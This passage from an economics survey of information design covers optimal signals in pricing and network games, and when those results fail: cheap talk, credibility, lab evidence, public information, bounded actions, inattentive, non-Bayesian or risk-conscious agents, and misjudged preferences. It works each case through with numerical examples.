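| Response when both shocks rise by one unit | 1.18 | 0.02 |
| Correlation between the two prices | 0.63 | almost −1 |

The third row shows that the jump is in how prices respond to a rise in demand that benefits both firms. Below the threshold, the platform lets the firms learn about such a rise, and both raise their prices. Above it, the platform hides almost all of this information to protect consumers. A noiseless rule with a response in between would not be obedient, because the firms would want to react more strongly than recommended. On both sides of the threshold, the firm with the stronger demand charges more, by 0.56 times the gap between the shocks.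 Smolin and Yamashita suggest that the correlation between prices can therefore help reveal whether a platform's information favours firms or consumers. They also warn that a slight change in a platform's aims could cause a sudden change in the market.

### Agents in a network

In the four-investor networks of Miyashita and Ui, where the designer maximises the investors' total payoff, the optimal recommendations contain noise only if the investors share one state. Miyashita and Ui measure this noise by dividing a recommendation's variance conditional on the state by its total variance. This ratio is the share of the variance that the state leaves unexplained, although they describe it as the share explained. With a common state, the ratio is positive whenever an investor learns only part of the state. With separate states that are not perfectly correlated, it is zero, so the recommendations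 are exact functions of the states, as in linear disclosure.

Although the four recommendations together always reveal the state, individual investors often learn much less. With separate states, each investor learns only part of their own state whenever neighbours affect one another. With a common state, each learns the whole state if the investments are complements or weak substitutes, but only part of it if they are strong substitutes.

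The network determines how strong substitution can be while full disclosure remains optimal. Let β be the effect of one neighbour's investment on an investor's return per unit. Miyashita and Ui's optimality condition implies that, with a common state, full disclosure is best in a ring of four investors as long as β is at least −1/6, and in a network where all four are linked to each other as long as β is at least −1/5. Measured by the total effect of all neighbours, these limits are −1/3 and −3/5.

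Miyashita and Ui relate this difference to the network's chromatic number, the fewest colours needed to label the agents so that no two neighbours share one. A ring of four needs two colours and the fully linked network needs four. When β = −1/4 in the ring, one optimal signal informs only the two investors of one colour, who sit on opposite sides. Neither has an informed neighbour, so each invests ω. If the state has variance 1, the investors' total payoff is 1, compared with 0.89 under full disclosure. In the fully linked network, any two informed investors are neighbours and interfere with each other, so the designer gains less from leaving some investors uninformed.

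In the star network, by contrast, full disclosure is optimal when β is high or low enough, but not at intermediate values. The central and outer investors are not interchangeable, so the designer cannot rely on a single cutoff for the strength of substitution.

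## Check the assumptions before trusting the answer

The optimal signals so far rely on the designer following the announced rule, and on agents having quadratic payoffs, updating by Bayes' rule and getting information only from the signal. If one of these assumptions fails, the same signal may still work, may need a small change, or may do worse than revealing nothing.

### A designer who can lie

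Suppose one agent wants their action a to match a state ω that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The designer's payoff is −(a − ω − b)², so the designer wants the action to exceed the state by b. With commitment, the designer should reveal everything regardless of b, for a gain of 1/12. Without commitment, a designer facing a trusting agent would see ω, report ω + b and get the ideal action. The agent expects this and stops believing exact reports.

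Crawford and Sobel showed in 1982 that messages can then reveal, at most, which of several intervals contains the state. At the boundary between two intervals, the designer must be indifferent between the two messages, so the boundary plus b must lie halfway between the two posterior means. With this uniform state, each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. If b = 0.1, only two intervals fit, 0 to 0.3 and 0.3 to 1. The posterior means are 0.15 and 0.65, and the gain falls to 0.053. If b is 1/4 or more, the agent learns nothing.

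The designer can recover most of this loss by learning less about the state. *Information Design in Cheap Talk* (2022) studies a sender who chooses an experiment but can lie about its outcome, and finds that the best experiment can be more or less informative than the best one under full commitment. In the example with b = 0.1, suppose the designer publicly runs a test that shows only which fifth of the range contains the state, so the possible posterior means are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. A designer who learns that the mean is 0.3 would like an action of 0.4, which is equally far from 0.3 and 0.5, so the designer gains nothing by lying. The gain from this test is 0.080, close to the 0.083 from full commitment.

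Some designers do not need to commit to a signal. In the two-investor game where the designer's payoff is cωA − A², the best signals for c between 0 and 4/3 produce the designer's favourite total in every state, so a designer who has seen ω and can send any recommendations has no reason to change them. When c = 2, the best signal is full disclosure, which produces a total of 2ω/3, but the designer prefers ω. Without commitment, the designer would exaggerate and the investors would stop believing the reports. The designer would also exaggerate for smaller c if the payoff contained an extra term such as bA, because the designer would then want to raise every recommendation.

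### When outsiders can check only the totals

Outsiders often see how many messages of each kind a designer sends, but not the rule for assigning them. For example, a university publishes its grade distribution. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, call a rule credible if the designer cannot profit by reassigning messages among states while keeping their overall frequencies the same.

A seller has 100 used cars, of which 30 are good, the same numbers as in the courtroom example. The buyer wants a car only if it is at least as likely as not to be good. With commitment, the seller passes all the good cars and 30 bad ones. But she values an unsold good car more than an unsold bad one, so she would rather fail the 30 good cars and pass 60 bad ones. The buyer would still see 60 passes and 40 failures. No informative rule is credible for this seller. A school that gains more from placing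 an able student than a weak one has the opposite incentive. Swapping grades would hurt it, so its best rule under commitment is credible. The prosecutor's rule is credible too, because he cares only about the number of convictions.

Suppose the designer's payoff is αa² + βaω + γa. Reassigning messages leaves the averages of a and a² unchanged, so it affects only the average of βaω. If β is positive, the designer wants high messages in high states, which full disclosure already provides. Full disclosure is therefore credible in the example above, whatever the bias b. If β is negative, the designer wants high messages in low states. Obedience requires Cov(a, ω) = Var(a), which cannot be negative, so the only credible rule is to disclose nothing. With the payoff a² − aω/2, for example, the designer would gain half the state's variance under commitment but gains nothing when the rule must be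 credible.

Lin and Liu prove a more general version. If the designer gains more from a higher action when the state is higher, a rule is credible exactly when it is monotone, meaning that higher states never lead to lower actions. A monotone rule can mix neighbouring states but cannot add noise that sometimes reverses the order. This restriction may remove the whole benefit of persuasion even when both parties want higher actions in higher states. With two states, a monotone rule can leave the agent uncertain after at most one recommended action, and in one of their examples the designer needs uncertainty after two to benefit.

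If outsiders could see the joint distribution of recommendations, that would restore the optimum for the two investors when c is above 4/3. Total investment under full disclosure rises with the state, so reassigning investment levels across states cannot raise the average of ωA.

### Payments, reputation and verifiable tests

Payments can also make messages believable. Kolotilin and Li (2019), in *Relational Communication*, study a sender and a receiver who meet repeatedly and can pay each other voluntarily, as a lobbyist and a politician might. They prove that the players can sustain a message rule if and only if it is monotone, meaning here that each message covers a single state or an unbroken interval. In the example with b = 0.1, the designer could pay the agent 0.2 times the reported state. Reporting a slightly higher state would bring the action closer to the designer's ideal, but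 the extra payment would exactly cancel the benefit. The agent can return the average payment, 0.1, in advance, so on average neither side loses money.

The relationship also gives the agent a reason to accept actions other than her favourite. Kolotilin and Li show that this can change the best signal. The sender should pool the extreme states, where the agent is most tempted to act in her own interest, if her favourite action responds more than twice as strongly to the state as the action that is best for the pair and the players are too impatient to enforce the latter in every state.

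Lin and Liu describe related work on reputation, in which a receiver who sees feedback about past states can discipline a sender. Even coarse feedback can sometimes substitute for commitment, but only if the parties meet often and the truth eventually comes out.

The other common defence is a test whose design is public and whose result the receiver can verify. This defence is weaker if the sender can run further tests in secret and show only the favourable results. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) prove that such a sender cannot get the commitment payoff in any equilibrium if the receiver is sufficiently uncertain about how many extra tests the sender can run and the sender can benefit from selective disclosure after the best public test. The second condition fails in the prosecutor example. After the message g the judge already convicts,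 and after i the defendant is certainly innocent, so further evidence could not help the prosecutor. The condition also fails when the sender's best signal is full disclosure, because nothing remains to be found. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) constructs tests for which the receiver takes the sender's selection into account and still ends up with the same beliefs as under commitment.

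### What people do in the laboratory

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested how much senders gain from commitment. Their 384 participants, all undergraduates at New York University, played 25 paid rounds in fixed roles with changing partners. In each round, the computer drew a ball from an urn holding one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for guessing its colour correctly, and the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red. This is the courtroom example with a prior of 1/3.

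The sender first announced a rule. After seeing the ball, the sender could secretly revise the rule, and the computer used the announced version with probability 0.2, 0.8 or 1. In half of the treatments the sender could send any message. In the other half, messages were verifiable, so the sender could stay silent about the colour but could not name the wrong one.

With unverifiable messages and full commitment, the sender's best rule is to say "red" for every red ball and for half of the blue ones. If the announced rule applies only 80% of the time, the sender should announce a stricter rule, with "red" for only three eighths of blue balls. The receiver expects the sender to say "red" for every blue ball when the rule doesn't apply, so the overall share of blue balls called "red" is again one half (0.8 × 3/8 + 0.2). If the announced rule applies less than half of the time, the receiver should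 ignore every message.

The authors measured information by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess that a Bayesian receiver would make from the sender's actual messages. The working paper, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019), gives these averages for the last ten rounds:

| Chance that the announced rule applies | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverifiable messages, predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
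| Unverifiable messages, observed | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Verifiable messages, predicted | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Verifiable messages, observed | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.77 |

Commitment moved behaviour in the predicted direction under both kinds of message, but the effect was 68% of the predicted size for unverifiable messages and only 26% for verifiable ones. In theory, verifiability should not matter under full commitment, yet verifiable messages carried more than twice as much information. Receivers' mistakes widened the gap. Based on their actual guesses, the correlations under full commitment were 0.22 for unverifiable messages and 0.68 for verifiable ones.

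Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of the gap to "commitment blindness", in which some senders behaved as though they could not commit. Such a sender always says "red" when messages are unverifiable, which gives receivers no information, and always reveals a red ball when messages are verifiable, which lets receivers work out the colour. Receivers did understand the effect of commitment. When a message taken at face value made red the more likely colour, they were about 40 percentage points more likely to guess red if the announced rule always applied than if it applied a fifth of the time. Senders also moved towards more informative rules when a treatment in the supplement to *Rules and Commitment in Communication* raised the belief at which receivers should guess red from 1/2 to 3/4.

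When senders cannot commit, experiments usually find that they convey more than equilibrium predicts and that receivers trust them too much. One possible explanation was that participants had to choose from a short list of messages. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* reports that the departures from equilibrium persist when people write in their own words.

Experiments with several agents are rarer. *Persuading an audience* (Ziegler, 2023) used an investment game in which two receivers each choose whether to invest. Participants followed 78% to 90% of the recommendations that satisfied obedience. When theory predicted that receivers would not follow every recommendation, they did so in 66% of periods. These results support the obedience constraints well, although participants made yes-or-no choices rather than choosing quantities.

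In theory, public messages should do better than private ones when investments are complements and worse when they are substitutes. Ziegler found that they did better with complements and equally well with substitutes. Receivers' choices were noisier after private messages, which are harder to reason about, and receivers invested less after getting bad advice that the other receiver didn't get. In a second experiment, human senders chose public messages 55% of the time.

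A designer should check the assumptions carefully when private signals have only a small advantage, because small errors can remove it. In the two-investor game at c = 1, the best private signals beat the best public one by 0.028. Random errors in total investment lower the gain by their variance, so errors with a standard deviation of 0.17 would remove the advantage if they occurred only under private signals. That is about a third of the standard deviation of total investment itself, which is 0.5.

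### Agents who already know something

The designer can account for what agents already know by adding obedience equations. Assuming that more public information can only help is riskier. Morris and Shin's "Social Value of Public Information" (2002), the source of the beauty contest model, is the standard reference on how it can do harm.

Suppose there are very many agents, and r again measures how much each cares about matching the others' actions. Everyone sees a public message with precision p, and each agent also sees a private message with precision s. They have no other information about the state. In equilibrium each agent puts the weight

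p / (p + (1 − r)s)

on the public message. The most accurate estimate of the state would give it the weight p/(p + s), which is smaller whenever r is positive. Agents overuse the public message because it also tells them what others will do.

The coordination part of Morris and Shin's payoff compares each agent's mismatch with the average mismatch. These terms cancel across the population, so welfare depends only on how close actions are to the state. The average squared distance is

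(p + (1 − r)²s) / (p + (1 − r)s)².

A slightly more precise public message raises this loss when

p < (1 − r)(2r − 1)s.

The condition can hold only if r exceeds 1/2, which means agents care more about matching one another than about matching the state. For r = 3/4 and s = 16, the threshold is p = 2.

| Precision of the public message | 0 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average squared distance from the state | 0.0625 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 | 0.0425 |
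| Average loss if matching also counts | 0.0625 | 0.0417 | 0.0208 | 0.0125 |

With these numbers, an institution that can only produce a message of precision 2 should stay silent, and one that can exceed 8 should publish. In general, for r above 1/2, publishing is better than silence when p is above (2r − 1)s. Lars Svensson pointed out in 2006 that improving a public message can do harm only in a narrow region, when p is below (1 − r)(2r − 1)s. Because (1 − r)(2r − 1) is never more than 1/8, the message must be less than an eighth as precise as people's private information for this to happen.

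The second row of the table adds the loss r(a − ā)² from missing the average action to (1 − r)(a − ω)². The total simplifies to (1 − r)/(p + (1 − r)s), which always falls as the public message improves. Agents behave identically in the two rows; only the measure of welfare differs. George-Marios Angeletos and Alessandro Pavan made this point for general quadratic economies in "Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information" (2007). Public information does harm when agents want to coordinate more than is good for the group. Morris and Shin's warning does not apply if coordination is as valuable to society as it is to the agents.

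### Agents who must report what they know

A designer who wants to use the agents' own information must first get it from them. Dai and Merotto (November 2026) show that price-setting firms that privately know their costs cannot usefully communicate with each other, but this result depends on how a firm's information affects its interest in its rivals' prices.

When rivals raise their prices, a firm wins customers and earns its markup on each one. A firm with higher costs charges a higher price but earns a lower markup, so the firms that want to charge the most gain the least when rivals raise their prices. Dai and Merotto show that the rival behaviour needed to reward honest reports then conflicts with what the firms would do after hearing the recommendations. If firms differ in demand instead, those with stronger demand charge higher prices and earn higher markups, and the conflict disappears.

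A working scheme for demand uses a cutoff. If every firm reports demand below it, the mediator sometimes reveals this. A firm that reports low demand therefore learns more about its rivals, but it faces lower expected prices from them than a firm that reports high demand, which gets no extra information. Only firms with very weak demand find this trade attractive, so the lowest possible demand must be far enough below the average.

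The semidefinite programme's solutions are normally distributed, and a firm learns the same amount from a normal signal whatever it reports. Honest reporting requires that amount to vary with the report, so Dai and Merotto conclude that none of their informative schemes can be normal. A programme that treats the firms' private facts as known to the designer will therefore return recommendations that a mediator without independent data cannot use. When sharing information could raise the firms' total payoff, the best honest scheme achieves strictly less than the programme's optimum, although no firm does worse than it would if no information were shared.

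### Payoffs that are not quadratic

With one agent and a quadratic payoff, either full disclosure or no disclosure is best. This result does not extend to other payoffs. In *Persuasion with Non-Linear Preferences*, Kolotilin, Corrao and Wolitzky (2022) study one agent whose expected payoff has a single peak at every belief. They prove that some optimal signal never pools more than two states in a message, and that disclosing nothing is almost never optimal when there are three or more states.

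For example, let ω be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, let the agent choose the posterior mean, and let the designer's payoff be (a − ω)³. A school that cares much more about a few badly over-placed students than about many slightly under-placed ones would have a payoff of this kind. Full disclosure and no disclosure both give an expected payoff of zero. The best signal has three messages:

| Message | Probability | States behind it | Action |
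|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4/9 | 1 (three quarters), −1 (one quarter) | 1/2 |
| Middle | 4/9 | 0 (three quarters), −1 (one quarter) | −1/4 |
| Low | 1/9 | −1 only | −1 |

The signal's expected payoff is 0.375. The optimality proof uses the multiplier (a + 1)², where a is the recommended action. In states −1, 0 and 1, the adjusted payoff (a − ω)³ + (a + 1)²(ω − a) is at most 0, 1/8 and 1, respectively. These bounds average 0.375, so no signal does better.

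Kolotilin and colleagues give conditions that predict which states to pool. If the agent chooses the posterior mean and the designer's marginal payoff from a higher action is convex in the state, more extreme pairs of states should lead to higher actions, as in this example. Under further conditions, the designer should either reveal every state or pair states from the outside inwards until only one is left.

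### Actions with limits

The result that information cannot change the average action also no longer holds when actions are bounded. Suppose an investor wants to match a state that is −1 or 1 with equal probability but cannot invest less than zero. Without information, the investor chooses 0. With full disclosure, the investor chooses 1 when the state is 1 and 0 when it is −1, so the average rises to 1/2. A designer who wants only more investment therefore gains from disclosure. Because the investor's response has a kink at zero, the concave envelope replaces the variance rule.

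Traffic is the most developed application with bounds, which arise because a road cannot carry a negative number of cars. Cianfanelli, Ambrogio and Como (2023), in *Information design in Bayesian routing games*, study many drivers who choose between two roads. Let the travel time on each road, in hours, be the share of drivers who take it, plus one if the road has an accident. Exactly one road has an accident, and each is equally likely.

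If the planner tells drivers which road is clear, they all take it and the average trip takes one hour. If the planner tells them nothing, they split evenly and the average is still one hour. Every other public message gives the same average. The planner would like a quarter of the drivers to take the blocked road, which would cut the average to 0.875 hours, and can achieve this with private recommendations. Whichever road is blocked, the planner sends a random quarter of the drivers to it and the rest to the clear road, without telling them which is which. A driver told to take road 1 thinks it is clear with probability 3/4 and expects a trip of 0.875 hours there, compared with 1.125 on road 2, so the driver follows the recommendation.

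Let x be the difference between the two roads' fixed delays, in hours. If x always lies between −2 and 2, Cianfanelli and colleagues' conditions reduce to E[x²] ≥ 2|E[x]|. When road 1 is slower by half an hour on average, the variance of x must be at least 0.75. More uncertainty makes the planner's task easier, because drivers who know the roads well have no reason to follow an inconvenient recommendation.

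If the accident adds three hours instead of one, the unrestricted formula gives minus one quarter as the optimal share of drivers on the blocked road. The true optimum is zero, which full disclosure achieves, so a road sign is enough. A designer who ignored the bound would look for a private signal that isn't needed.

*On Optimality of Private Information in Bayesian Routing Games* (Ambrogio, Cianfanelli and Como, 2025) extends the conditions to networks in which the traffic on each road determines how many drivers take each route. The exact conditions are hard to interpret, and the simpler sufficient conditions become stricter as the networks become more general.

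### Agents who do not attend to everything

"Optimal Attention Management" (Elliot Lipnowski, Laurent Mathevet and Dong Wei, 2022) studies a designer who wants an agent to decide well but does not count the agent's effort in processing information. Payoffs are quadratic. Full disclosure would be best if the agent absorbed everything, but the agent may ignore some of the information, so the designer can do better by offering less.

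The effect is easy to reproduce with the states −1, 0 and 1, again equally likely. Let the agent's cost be κ times the sum of the squared changes in the three probabilities, and measure the quality of decisions by the variance of the posterior mean. If κ is below 1/2, the agent fully absorbs full disclosure and the variance is 0.67. If κ is slightly above 1/2, the agent responds to full disclosure by absorbing only a two-way summary, in which the state 0 counts half the time as high and half the time as low, and the variance falls to 0.44. If the designer instead reveals only whether the state is −1, with the same κ, the agent absorbs this fully and the variance is 0.50.

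Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei find that the best disclosure with three states distorts the information when attention costs are intermediate. As the cost rises, the designer switches abruptly from downplaying the state to exaggerating it. A designer who suspects inattention should therefore add a constraint that the agent be willing to absorb the whole message.

### Agents who do not use Bayes' rule

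Many people move their beliefs too little when they get new evidence. Suppose the agent's belief moves only a share z of the way from the prior to the Bayesian posterior. With a prior mean of zero, an agent who wants to match the state then chooses zm instead of m. For a designer whose ideal action is kω, the gain becomes

(2kz − z²)Var(m),

so disclosure helps when k is above z/2 instead of 1/2. At z = 0.7, a designer with k = 0.4 should reveal everything, whereas facing a Bayesian agent the same designer should say nothing. Sluggish agents respond less, which suits a designer who wanted a muted response.

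Azrieli and Das (2026) show in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* that repetition also becomes useful. One message can do whatever a sequence can when the agent is Bayesian, but the sluggish agent's belief moves 70% of the way to the truth after one hearing and 91% after two. A designer with k = 1 should therefore keep repeating the truth. Azrieli and Das prove that a sender with Crawford and Sobel's constant bias gains from repetition too.

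Repetition can shift the average action. Suppose the state is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the designer reveals it once if it is −1 and twice if it is 1. The agent then chooses −0.7 in the first case and 0.91 in the second, for an average of 0.105, although the prior mean is zero. A designer whose payoff is linear in the agent's belief can therefore gain from persuasion, which would be impossible with a Bayesian agent.

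### Agents who care about the worst cases

The argument for replacing messages with recommendations assumes that the agent judges actions by expected payoff. Chen (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with a Risk-Conscious Receiver*, shows that the argument fails when the agent instead uses conditional value at risk, the average payoff over the worst outcomes that together have a fixed probability.

Suppose an investor judges a project by the average of its worst half of outcomes and gets 0 from not investing. A steady project returns 1 for certain. A volatile one returns 8 with probability 3/4 and −6 with probability 1/4, so its worst half averages (8 − 6)/2 = 1. The investor accepts either project when told which it is. But suppose the two projects are equally likely and the designer says only "invest" in both cases. The outcomes are then −6 with probability 1/8, 1 with probability 1/2 and 8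 with probability 3/8. The worst half consists of all the losses and three quarters of the steady returns. It averages −0.75, so the investor refuses.

The designer can fix this by adding some information to the recommendation. With finitely many states, the investor's valuation of each action is the highest of a short list of linear functions of the belief. Chen proves that the designer loses nothing by sending the recommended action together with the function that is highest at the investor's belief, such as "invest, steady" or "invest, volatile". The problem is then a linear programme of manageable size, but it can become intractable if the list of functions is too long to write out and the designer knows it only through a compact description.

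### A designer who misjudges the agents

The prosecutor's best investigation leaves the judge exactly indifferent. If she actually needs a probability of guilt of 0.51 to convict, his conviction rate falls from 60% to zero. He can guard against this by aiming for a posterior of 0.52, which still gets him convictions in 0.3/0.52 = 58% of cases.

In *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences*, Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky (2026) study a sender who knows each of the receiver's payoffs only to within a small interval, and who either maximises the worst-case payoff or minimises the worst-case regret. In games with finitely many states and actions, the sender's payoff under either criterion stays close to the full-knowledge payoff exactly when the full-knowledge payoff does not depend on how the receiver breaks ties. This condition holds for almost all payoffs.

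In exceptional cases, a small change in the receiver's preferences can greatly reduce the sender's payoff. Suppose a job candidate is qualified with probability 0.5 and values a long-term contract at 1 and a short-term one at 0.1. The recruiter is indifferent between the two contracts if he is certain she is qualified, and strictly prefers the short-term one at every other belief. If he breaks ties in her favor, fully revealing whether she is qualified gives her an expected payoff of 0.5. If he likes the long-term contract even slightly less, he never offers it, and no signal gives her more than 0.1. Her payoff is this sensitive because no belief makes him strictly prefer the long-term contract.

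With quadratic payoffs, a small error in the assumptions does not make the designer's payoff drop suddenly, because actions change gradually. In the two-investor game at c = 1, suppose the designer informs only investor 1 and believes the own-cost coefficient is 2, but it is really 2.2. The investor chooses ω/2.2 instead of ω/2, and the gain falls only from 0.250 to 0.248. The optimal signal can still change abruptly, as it does for Smolin and Yamashita's pricing platform. Near the point where it changes, choosing the wrong signal reduces the designer's payoff only slightly, but it may greatly help or hurt the firms and their customers.
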